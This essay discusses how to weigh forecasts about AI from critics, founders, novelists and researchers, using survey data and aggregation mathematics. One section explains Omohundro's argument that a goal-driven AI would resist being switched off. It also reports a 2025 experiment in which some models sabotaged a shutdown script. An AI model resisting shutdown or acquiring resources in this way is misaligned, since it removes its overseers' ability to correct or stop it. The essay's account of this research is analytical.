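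Dreyfus thought the programs had all stalled because they needed every relevant fact in explicit form. Someone betting on a horse race can usually go by the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, but if it ignores unusual facts, it will sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus argued that people avoid the problem by keeping such possibilities at the edge of their attention. They also tolerate ambiguity, and settle what a word means only as precisely as the situation requires.

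From this he predicted how far digital computers would get with four kinds of activity.

| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus in 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes | Computers can do it | They could already |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, basic logic | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | Only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players and have proved famous conjectures |
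| Everyday, informal tasks | Translating natural language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Digital computers cannot do it | Neural networks do all of these on digital computers |

Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's analysis astonishingly good for its time, and often right for the right reasons. Programmers did fail to write rules for everyday language and context. But Dreyfus also suggested that progress was near its limit, and that truly intelligent machines would need non-digital hardware. He had noticed that people learn informal tasks from examples rather than rules, but digital computers can learn from examples too, as Frank Rosenblatt had shown on a small scale in the 1950s.

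*What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces Dreyfus's pessimism about chess to an incomplete list of options. A computer could follow every line of play, but there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. It could use a mathematical shortcut, as it can in the matchstick game nim, but nobody knew of one for chess. Or it could apply experts' rules about which moves deserve attention, but Dreyfus believed that experts could not turn that skill into rules. The list left out the use of past games. Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, and when a position had come up before, it could favour the moves that had worked. This let it use the experts' judgment without anyone having to explain it.

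Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw this weakness early. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he complained that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none could work. Papert particularly enjoyed Dreyfus's doubt that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

Other people's retellings have made Dreyfus's forecasts harder to score. Newspapers later reported him as saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, when he had only described one game from 1960. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that Dreyfus had ruled out good computer chess forever, and Dreyfus replied that he had always thought it possible in principle. Martin and Williams find that he had allowed for this in 1965, but had also listed chess among the "uncomputable games".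 Dreyfus was also persistently pessimistic, with book-length critiques in 1972 and 1992, and anyone who always predicts disappointment will be right whenever progress stalls.

Dreyfus's opponents had looked much better qualified. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think a careful reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust such experts over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong. This case does not show that outsiders are usually right, because Armstrong and colleagues picked famous cases, and they believe most outsiders' predictions fail.

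### What the Chinese room leaves open

In 1980, John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, published a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room with instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, though he knows no Chinese. People pass in questions, and by following the instructions he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running a program understands none either. Some critics reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside does not, and no test of performance can settle the dispute.

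Searle accepted that a computer might behave exactly like a person. So someone who shares his view can agree that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but deny that it understands what a prime number is.

Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless extract some forecasts from the intuitions behind the argument. Searle thought that AI researchers were misleading themselves with labels. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, could obey an order to pick up a big red block, but it could do nothing with those concepts outside its simulated world. This suggests that programs built from such symbols would not become generally intelligent, and they did not. Searle also believed that brains, unlike formal programs, produce understanding. If understanding helps performance, a team building AI from brain-like parts should beat a team writing ordinary software. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought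 it too early to judge that prediction. Software is now far ahead, although it has received nearly all the money. Today's neural networks borrow ideas from the brain but are still programs on ordinary chips, so their success does not support Searle's intuition.

Some recent critics have moved from Dreyfus's kind of claim to Searle's. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that deep learning avoids the problem Dreyfus identified, but that a network only calculates what is relevant and does not care about it. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), conclude that AI has not fully disproved Dreyfus, partly because a system that appears to reason morally may be imitating moral reasoning. These may be good points about minds, but if any success can count as imitation, no success can refute the claim, and an employer cannot use it to predict what AI will do next year. Rapaport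 (2026) argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent.

### The chess robot that won't switch off

Claims about what AI would do under stated conditions are more useful to a forecaster. At a 2008 conference on AGI, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that even a chess robot could do harm (*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). In the accompanying paper, he argued that without special precautions such a robot would resist any attempt to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety (Omohundro, 2008).

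Nobody would have to program these "drives", because they follow from the goal. Suppose the robot cares only about winning, expects to win 1,000 more games, and sees a 5% chance that its owner will switch it off today. Preventing that would save 50 expected wins, so the robot should do it if the effort uses up fewer than 50 wins. The calculation leaves out the owner's wishes unless a designer includes them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood the idea easily, while some adults at his lectures had stood up and screamed at him.

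Armstrong and colleagues separate a weak version of the claim, that AI systems could develop such drives, from a strong version, that they very probably would. They regard the weak version as nearly certain. The strong version needs further assumptions, and people are a possible counterexample. Many people turn down powerful careers, and hardly anyone pursues a single goal at the expense of everything else. Omohundro expected AI systems to become more consistent because others can exploit an inconsistent agent. But people who buy overpriced extended warranties lose only small sums, so they are under little pressure to become perfectly rational. The strong version is most plausible for a machine with a simple goal in a highly competitive environment.

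Experiments can test a conditional forecast like this one, even though it sets no date. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models, while working through mathematics problems, sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. That fits the weak version well, and it also fits Omohundro's proviso about special precautions, though a clear instruction is a much simpler precaution than he seems to have had in mind.

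### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's forecasts

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom built a broader case on similar ideas. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine might not share human values. He also argued that machines with quite different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

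Bostrom has made few dated forecasts and hedged them. In 1998 he set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, but later added that he put the chance below 50%. In 2014 he wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. This was too cautious, as DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years later.

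His broader expectations have a mixed record so far. He thought that AI would probably move quickly from human ability to far beyond it, and that one project might gain a decisive lead. These predictions concern what happens after AI matches people, so they have not yet been properly tested, though several companies have so far stayed within months of one another. He also stressed how hard it would be to write human values into a program. Language models learned much about those values from text, which few people foresaw in 2014. A narrower version of his worry remains, because a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else.

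Yudkowsky, who never attended high school or university, did much worse with his early dates. In 1999 he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. Around 2001 he thought his own small team could build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably early in that range. He has since disowned much of his writing from those years. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single project might suddenly improve its AI to overwhelming power. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many organisations, which is closer to what has happened so far.

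Yudkowsky later became wary of predicting dates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) criticizes dating AGI from estimates of the brain's computing power, as Kurzweil had done. In an imaginary dialogue set in the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec uses such reasoning to predict AGI in about 2010. But Yudkowsky did better than the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on one question that anyone can score. In early 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at more than 16%, while Christiano said less than 8%. If we treat those limits as their forecasts, their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85. Both scores are poor, though Yudkowsky's is better. The XPT's domain experts were close to Christiano.

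In December 2024 Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, because they would predictably hear that news one day. They heard it 23 months later. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in about 2035, according to a post that Mowshowitz reprints. Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting the proof but not its timing, since he gave no date. In July 2026 a writer called Myk gave a date that was right to the day by one way of counting. But it came from a comic story in which AI overturns Gödel's theorem the following February, and it had no reasoning behind it that could help with the next forecast.

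Yudkowsky's main forecast is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Nobody has built such an AI, so nothing that has happened so far could refute the forecast. His failed predictions about nanotechnology and his success with the Olympiad are only indirect evidence about whether it is right.

### When the speaker matters

Critics often object that Yudkowsky has no standing in AI research, and some cite citation counts. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, reports that he has 1,021 citations and an h-index of 13, meaning that 13 of his papers have at least 13 citations each. LeCun has 293,633 citations and an h-index of 140. MacDonald also cites a website's poll of ten AI specialists which, unlike Etzioni's, included a question about danger. Eight of the ten thought AI unlikely to threaten humanity's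 existence.

Even if citations measure expertise, they do not settle the dispute, since Hinton and Bengio have more citations than LeCun and warn of extinction. Some of the well-cited specialists in MacDonald's poll also made claims about AI's limits that now look wrong. Scott Fahlman (12,341 citations) thought an AI takeover impossible for the next couple of decades, and wrote that recent advances were in recognising patterns, not in planning. Alan Bundy (10,049 citations) noted that Deep Blue could only play chess and that other successful systems were just as narrow, but a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

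Yudkowsky's defenders can also reply that an argument should be judged by its premises, whoever makes it. That is right when readers can check the premises. Yampolskiy, who has about six times as many citations as Yudkowsky, argues that nobody can fully control an AI because someone could order it to disobey. Obeying that order would mean disobeying, and disobeying it would mean the AI was out of control. A careful reader can see without any training that this proves little, despite Yampolskiy's citations. A machine that carried out every order except contradictory ones, which no machine can carry out, would be as controllable as anyone could reasonably want.

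The reply fails when a premise is technical. Anyone can follow why a machine whose only goal is to win at chess would have reason to stay switched on. But most readers cannot test whether companies' training methods will produce machines with such single-minded goals, and Yudkowsky's case depends on premises of that kind. Readers therefore have to rely on Goldman's other kinds of evidence about the speaker. One good sign is that specialists accept the premise even though they reject the conclusion.

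Readers can also compare a speaker's confidence with the number of premises in the argument. If a conclusion needs five independent premises, a speaker who is 95% sure of it must be about 99% sure of each premise. Yudkowsky could answer that survival is the outcome with many requirements. If five independent things must each go right and each has a 50% chance, humanity's chance is about 3%. Both calculations are correct, so the result depends on how the speaker divides up the question, and a reader who cannot judge the individual probabilities learns little from multiplying them.

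### Knowing the arguments and believing them

Perhaps many AI researchers are unworried about existential risk because they have never encountered the arguments for it. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. About ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

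| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser | 77% |

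Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all. Since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, many accepted the idea without being familiar with the term.

People who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationships were weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It was almost unrelated to the view that AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, which 77% of respondents held.

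Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. This may be true, since people who study epidemiology probably worry more about pandemics because they know more. But people also learn about things they already believe in, which is mainly why those who can define astrological terms are more likely to believe in astrology. Someone already worried about AI has more reason to read Bostrom, and may then join a safety fellowship and receive Field's questionnaire. The response rate was also low, so interested people may be overrepresented among those who answered.

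A randomised part of the survey gives a little evidence against the ignorance explanation. Field assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage. A few minutes' reading is also a weak treatment. A better experiment would pay randomly chosen researchers to study the strongest arguments on both sides for several weeks, then compare them with colleagues who did not.

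### How much evidence does a warning need?

Philosophers can also say what people should do with an uncertain argument. Huw Price, a former academic director of two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. A 1% chance of an explosion was reason enough to wait for a warmer day, even though anyone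 who forecast one on every launch would nearly always have been wrong.

Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough guide for AI. Even a risk that small, applied to 8 billion people, amounts to 800 expected deaths. He therefore thinks people who dismiss the danger must meet a far higher standard of proof than those who warn of it, even if they are AI experts. In 2023 the journal *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, which Price called little short of reckless. The same reasoning favours Omohundro, whose claims Armstrong and colleagues rated much higher as warnings of possible outcomes than as claims about what must happen.

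A serious problem with Price's rule is that its low bar also admits warnings about holding AI back. Someone could warn that without advanced AI people will fail to stop a future pandemic, or that a country that pauses will leave the technology to a more reckless rival. Those outcomes are also terrible and hard to rule out, so the rule gives no way to choose between the competing warnings. NASA would have lost little by delaying a launch, but delaying AI might mean going without new medicines for years. Also, no one could show that a new technology carries a risk below 1 in 10 million, because measuring so small a risk takes a long history of use. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

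Price responds that the rule concerns what people should take seriously and does not by itself require a ban. The *Challenger* engineers, who had raised the problem with the seals six months earlier, wanted only to delay one launch. For AI, the rule likewise supports modest precautions much more clearly than a halt to development.

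## What is gained and lost by counting non-academic forecasters?

A founder or futurist who is less accurate than the academics can still improve a group's forecast if they make different mistakes. If researchers tend to name dates that are too late and founders tend to name dates that are too early, averaging the dates will cancel some of the errors. But if the researchers were right, including the founders' dates will make the average less accurate.

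### The diversity prediction theorem

A short piece of algebra shows when outsiders help. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individual forecasts − variance of the forecasts

The variance of a group's forecasts is their average squared distance from the group's average, so it measures how much the members disagree. For example, three academics might expect AGI in 2055, 2060 and 2065, while two founders expect it in 2027 and 2029.

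| AGI arrives in | Who is counted | Average forecast | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | Academics | 2060 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225 |
| 2045 | Academics and founders | 2047.2 | 261 | 256.2 | 4.84 |
| 2058 | Academics | 2060 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 4 |
| 2058 | Academics and founders | 2047.2 | 372.8 | 256.2 | 116.64 |

If AGI arrives in 2045, the founders are worse forecasters than the academics on average, yet adding them cuts the group's error from 15 years to about two. If it arrives in 2058, adding them raises the error from two years to almost 11. They add the same amount of disagreement in both cases. Adding them lowers the error if AGI arrives before the middle of 2053, halfway between the group's average forecasts with and without them, and raises it if AGI arrives later.

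*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the theorem shows more diverse groups to be more accurate only when the groups being compared have the same average individual error. People often cite the theorem without this condition. Adding someone with unusual views usually changes both the group's diversity and its average individual error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case with two forecasts in which the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of their average grows more than fortyfold. Page himself has written that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals.

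The theorem guarantees that the average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. This holds for probabilities too, because the Brier score is a squared error, with lower scores being better. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1, another gives it 0.6, and it happens, their scores are 0.81 and 0.16, which average 0.485. Their average forecast of 0.35 scores 0.4225. Averaging therefore makes sense for someone who would otherwise pick a forecaster at random, but not for someone who knows which forecaster is better.

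Real forecasts give less reason to seek out disagreement than the theorem seems to. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied five decades of forecasts by professional economists for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average forecast tended to be less accurate when the economists disagreed more, probably because hard questions cause both disagreement and error. The average beat most individual economists in fewer than 70% of cases. When founders' and academics' forecasts of AGI are decades apart, the gap may mainly reflect how hard the question is.

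### How many independent voices?

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters do not share. If ten founders all assume that computing power is the only obstacle to AGI, and they are wrong, their average will be wrong too. The statistician Leslie Kish published a formula in 1965 for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

independent voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of n forecasters counts for n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Ten founders whose errors correlate at 0.8 therefore count for 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more founders would barely help, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives this limit for experts in general. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision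 and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low".

The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has enough settled forecasts from founders to measure it. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels with 698 experts in other fields and found an average correlation of 0.39. If that holds for AI academics, who have similar training and read the same papers, ten of them provide about as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters, and the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey provide about as much as 2.6. A survey of that size measures very precisely what researchers believe, but it is hardly better than a small one for predicting when AGI will arrive.

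This is the best argument for counting outsiders. Adding ten more academics to a panel of ten would raise it from 2.2 independent voices to 2.4. Adding a single founder instead would raise it to 3.2, if the founder's errors were unrelated to the academics' and no larger. Most of the gain would come from that first founder, since nine more would add only another 0.2.

Both conditions are generous. A forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large adds only a quarter as much information, so the ten founders would add about 0.3 voices instead of 1.2, which is still more than ten extra academics would add. But founders and academics share many sources, so their errors are less independent than the calculation assumes.

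A crowd can add little when its members share their errors, as an experiment with AI systems shows. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical models, but no mixture beat the best model. Letting the models debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error almost unchanged.

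*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's forecasts became more alike after they saw one another's answers, and could become less accurate as a group. An organiser who includes outsiders for their independence should therefore collect their forecasts before any discussion.

### Who gets heard

Calculations like these assume that an organiser chooses the forecasters. In public debate, fame and boldness have more influence on who gets heard. A founder who says that AGI will arrive next year is more likely to make news than one who gives a 30-year range, so the public hears from a biased sample of founders.

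A spectacular success is a poor way to identify good forecasters. In 2010 the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey and found that those who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Someone who constantly makes extreme forecasts will be right whenever something extreme happens, and may become famous for it.

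Another problem with opening a panel to everyone is that the people with most to gain have the most reason to join. Suppose ten employees of AI companies join the three academics, and all ten say 2028. The average moves from 2060 to 2035 and the median moves to 2028. By Kish's formula, the ten new forecasts may provide little more information than one, but they count as ten votes. LEAP limits this risk by giving its four professions equal weight.

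A panel restricted to published AI researchers would also have missed some correct insights. People inside AI companies were warning that AI was speeding up their research before METR could confirm it, and the philosopher Dreyfus saw why the programs of the 1960s would stall.

Averages are also a bad way to handle warnings. If nine people put the chance of an accident at 0.1% and an engineer who has seen a faulty part says 30%, the median is 0.1%, and anyone who reads only the median won't learn about the part. An organiser can avoid this by publishing the reasons for unusual forecasts and asking someone to check those reasons, whether or not the forecasts count toward the average.

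### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately. The XPT did this, and a single pooled figure would have hidden the roughly eightfold gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts. Separate figures can also correct assumptions about who is optimistic. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, which Good Judgment quotes, superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's ability to forecast. Their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, and AI had probably matched them by July 2026. But readers are left to combine the separate forecasts themselves, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do it well.

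Medians protect against a few extreme answers. The three academics and two founders have a median of 2055, so adding the founders moves the median by five years, compared with almost 13 for the average. The median is much better than the average if AGI arrives in 2058, but if it arrives in 2045, the median loses most of the accuracy gained by including the founders. Medians improved accuracy in the XPT, but they don't protect against a large group with a shared interest, such as the ten employees who all said 2028.

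How a panel combines its members' uncertainty may matter even more. In 49 specialist panels that Cooke discusses, averaging the experts' best guesses gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value, because a few very large errors dominated the average. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, then taking the median, reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value.

Weighting experts by their answers to test questions, as Cooke's method does, reduced the error further, to 2.2 times the true value. Cooke was assessing his own method, but other researchers have also found that weights help. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, David Budescu and Eva Chen analysed 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. Giving weight to those who had improved the group's forecast worked better than equal weights or weights based on individual accuracy.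 Their method suits outsiders, because someone who is often wrong can still earn weight by being right when everyone else is wrong.

An organiser can go further and keep only a few proven forecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared small groups drawn from the top 2% of earlier contestants with larger groups of everyone else. On 136 questions, the small groups were 21% more accurate. Groups of just 24 to 28 top forecasters did better than a simple average of more than 300 others. When there is little past data, a milder version of the same idea is averaging the forecasts of the few people with the best records, a group that Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* calls a "select crowd".

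The questions in that contest typically stayed open for 82 days, and most people who forecast AGI have no comparable track record. Superforecasters underestimated AI despite good results on political questions, so an AI panel should be tested on questions about AI. Even then, short-term accuracy may help little with forecasts for 2050, just as it helped little with long-term risk in the XPT.

Strict selection can also remove useful disagreement. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) shows mathematically that accuracy and diversity trade off linearly in large groups. A somewhat less accurate philosopher can therefore be worth including if their errors differ enough from everyone else's, but a much less accurate one is not.

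Disclosure of interests may backfire, even though it is easy and sounds sensible. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if they did not have to disclose this and about $24 if they did, perhaps because they felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

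Founders differ from those advisers because readers already know that the head of an AI company has a stake in AI. Readers would learn more from disclosures by academics with consulting contracts and by forecasters who sell predictions. A newspaper should still print a founder's financial interest, but it should not expect readers to work out how many years to add to the predicted date. Printing an independent forecast beside the founder's would help them more.

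The last remedy is to ask each group only about what it is in a position to know. Founders can say what they plan to spend and how unreleased models perform. Academics can explain where present methods fail, and economists can estimate how quickly employers will adopt something that works. A philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a novelist may think of a consequence that nobody has asked about. Past forecasts give this approach some support, since company leaders have forecast their own technology much better than its effect on jobs. But no study appears to have compared dividing questions this way with asking everyone every question. Splitting a question into parts also takes judgment, and whoever does it may leave out an important part.

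### The five groups of 80,000 Hours

Most readers have no test scores to weight forecasters by, so they have to rely on judgment. 80,000 Hours does this openly in its review of AGI forecasts, which lists the strengths and weaknesses of five groups in a table.

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | Date of forecast | Weaknesses, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | January 2025 | Reasons to hype, past optimism |
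| Published AI researchers | About 2032 | 2023 | No forecasting expertise, inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2027 | January 2025 | Apparently selected for interest in AI |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | 2047 | 2022 | Less knowledge of AI, forecast made before the boom |
| Samotsvety | About 2029 | 2023 | Selected for thinking AI important |

The table is useful because it lets readers judge the researchers as well as the founders by their record, without taking any group as the standard for the rest. In 2022, for example, the researchers expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already.

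80,000 Hours puts "some weight on all the groups" but never says how much. A plain average of the five dates is 2032, but three of the five rows are forecasting groups, so equal weights give forecasters 60% of the total. Treating those three as one group brings the average to about 2031, and leaving out the XPT because its forecasts are out of date brings it to the middle of 2028. Averaging dates is crude, but it shows that the choice of groups and weights can move the answer by several years.

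The dates are not strictly comparable either. The researchers' question covered every task people do, while the three forecasting groups used a four-part definition that includes robotics. The company leaders said AGI would arrive in two to five years but gave no clear definition and no probability, and 80,000 Hours turned this into a 25% chance by 2026. The forecasts also span more than two years of rapid progress. By February 2026 the Metaculus date had moved from 2027 to 2029. The article's text includes this change, but its table still lists 2027.

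The table also doesn't show how large the weaknesses are. "Incentives to hype" might justify adding one year to the founders' date, or ten. The groups are not independent, because Metaculus forecasters in 2025 could read what all the others had published. The table includes no economists or philosophers.

80,000 Hours concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility but that many expect it much later. This conclusion is broad enough to survive all these objections. The article argues that the early dates should be taken seriously because you would not board a plane if 30% of experts said it would explode and 70% said it wouldn't. That is right if the 30% have looked at the plane. If they are all repeating one mechanic's opinion, the passenger should find out what evidence the mechanic had.

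### Reading a founder and a novelist

Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2030 combines two claims, one about what AI will be able to do and one about how employers will use it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most of this work by then, and a 15% chance that, if it can, employers will have cut half the jobs by the same date. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.15 = 9%.

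Amodei sees unreleased models, so the reader might raise the first figure from 60% to 75%, and would raise it further if he had nothing to sell. He has no special knowledge of how employers in general hire, so the second figure should stay at 15%, and the overall chance rises only to about 11%. If Altman then says the same thing, the estimate should change little, because two founders whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.1 independent forecasters. An economist with good evidence that companies are reorganising quickly could change the estimate much more. That evidence might double the second figure, which would double the overall chance to about 22%.

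Among the novelists, Vinge gave the clearest date, saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had no product to sell, but he relied on the same hardware trends as Kurzweil and many researchers, so his forecast was not independent of theirs.

Vinge's date is also too old to be given any weight in an average. If "surprised" again means a 5% chance at each end, with the rest spread evenly, his forecast leaves about 14% for 2027 to 2030 and 5% for all later years. If superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026, the forecast will therefore imply a 73% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030. That number follows from the range he chose in 1993 and reflects no knowledge of present-day AI, and he cannot revise it because he died in 2024.

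Vinge's argument that machines would design better machines deserves more attention, because it does not depend on the date he forecast. A panel could ask its academics and founders how much AI will speed up AI research next year, then score their answers.
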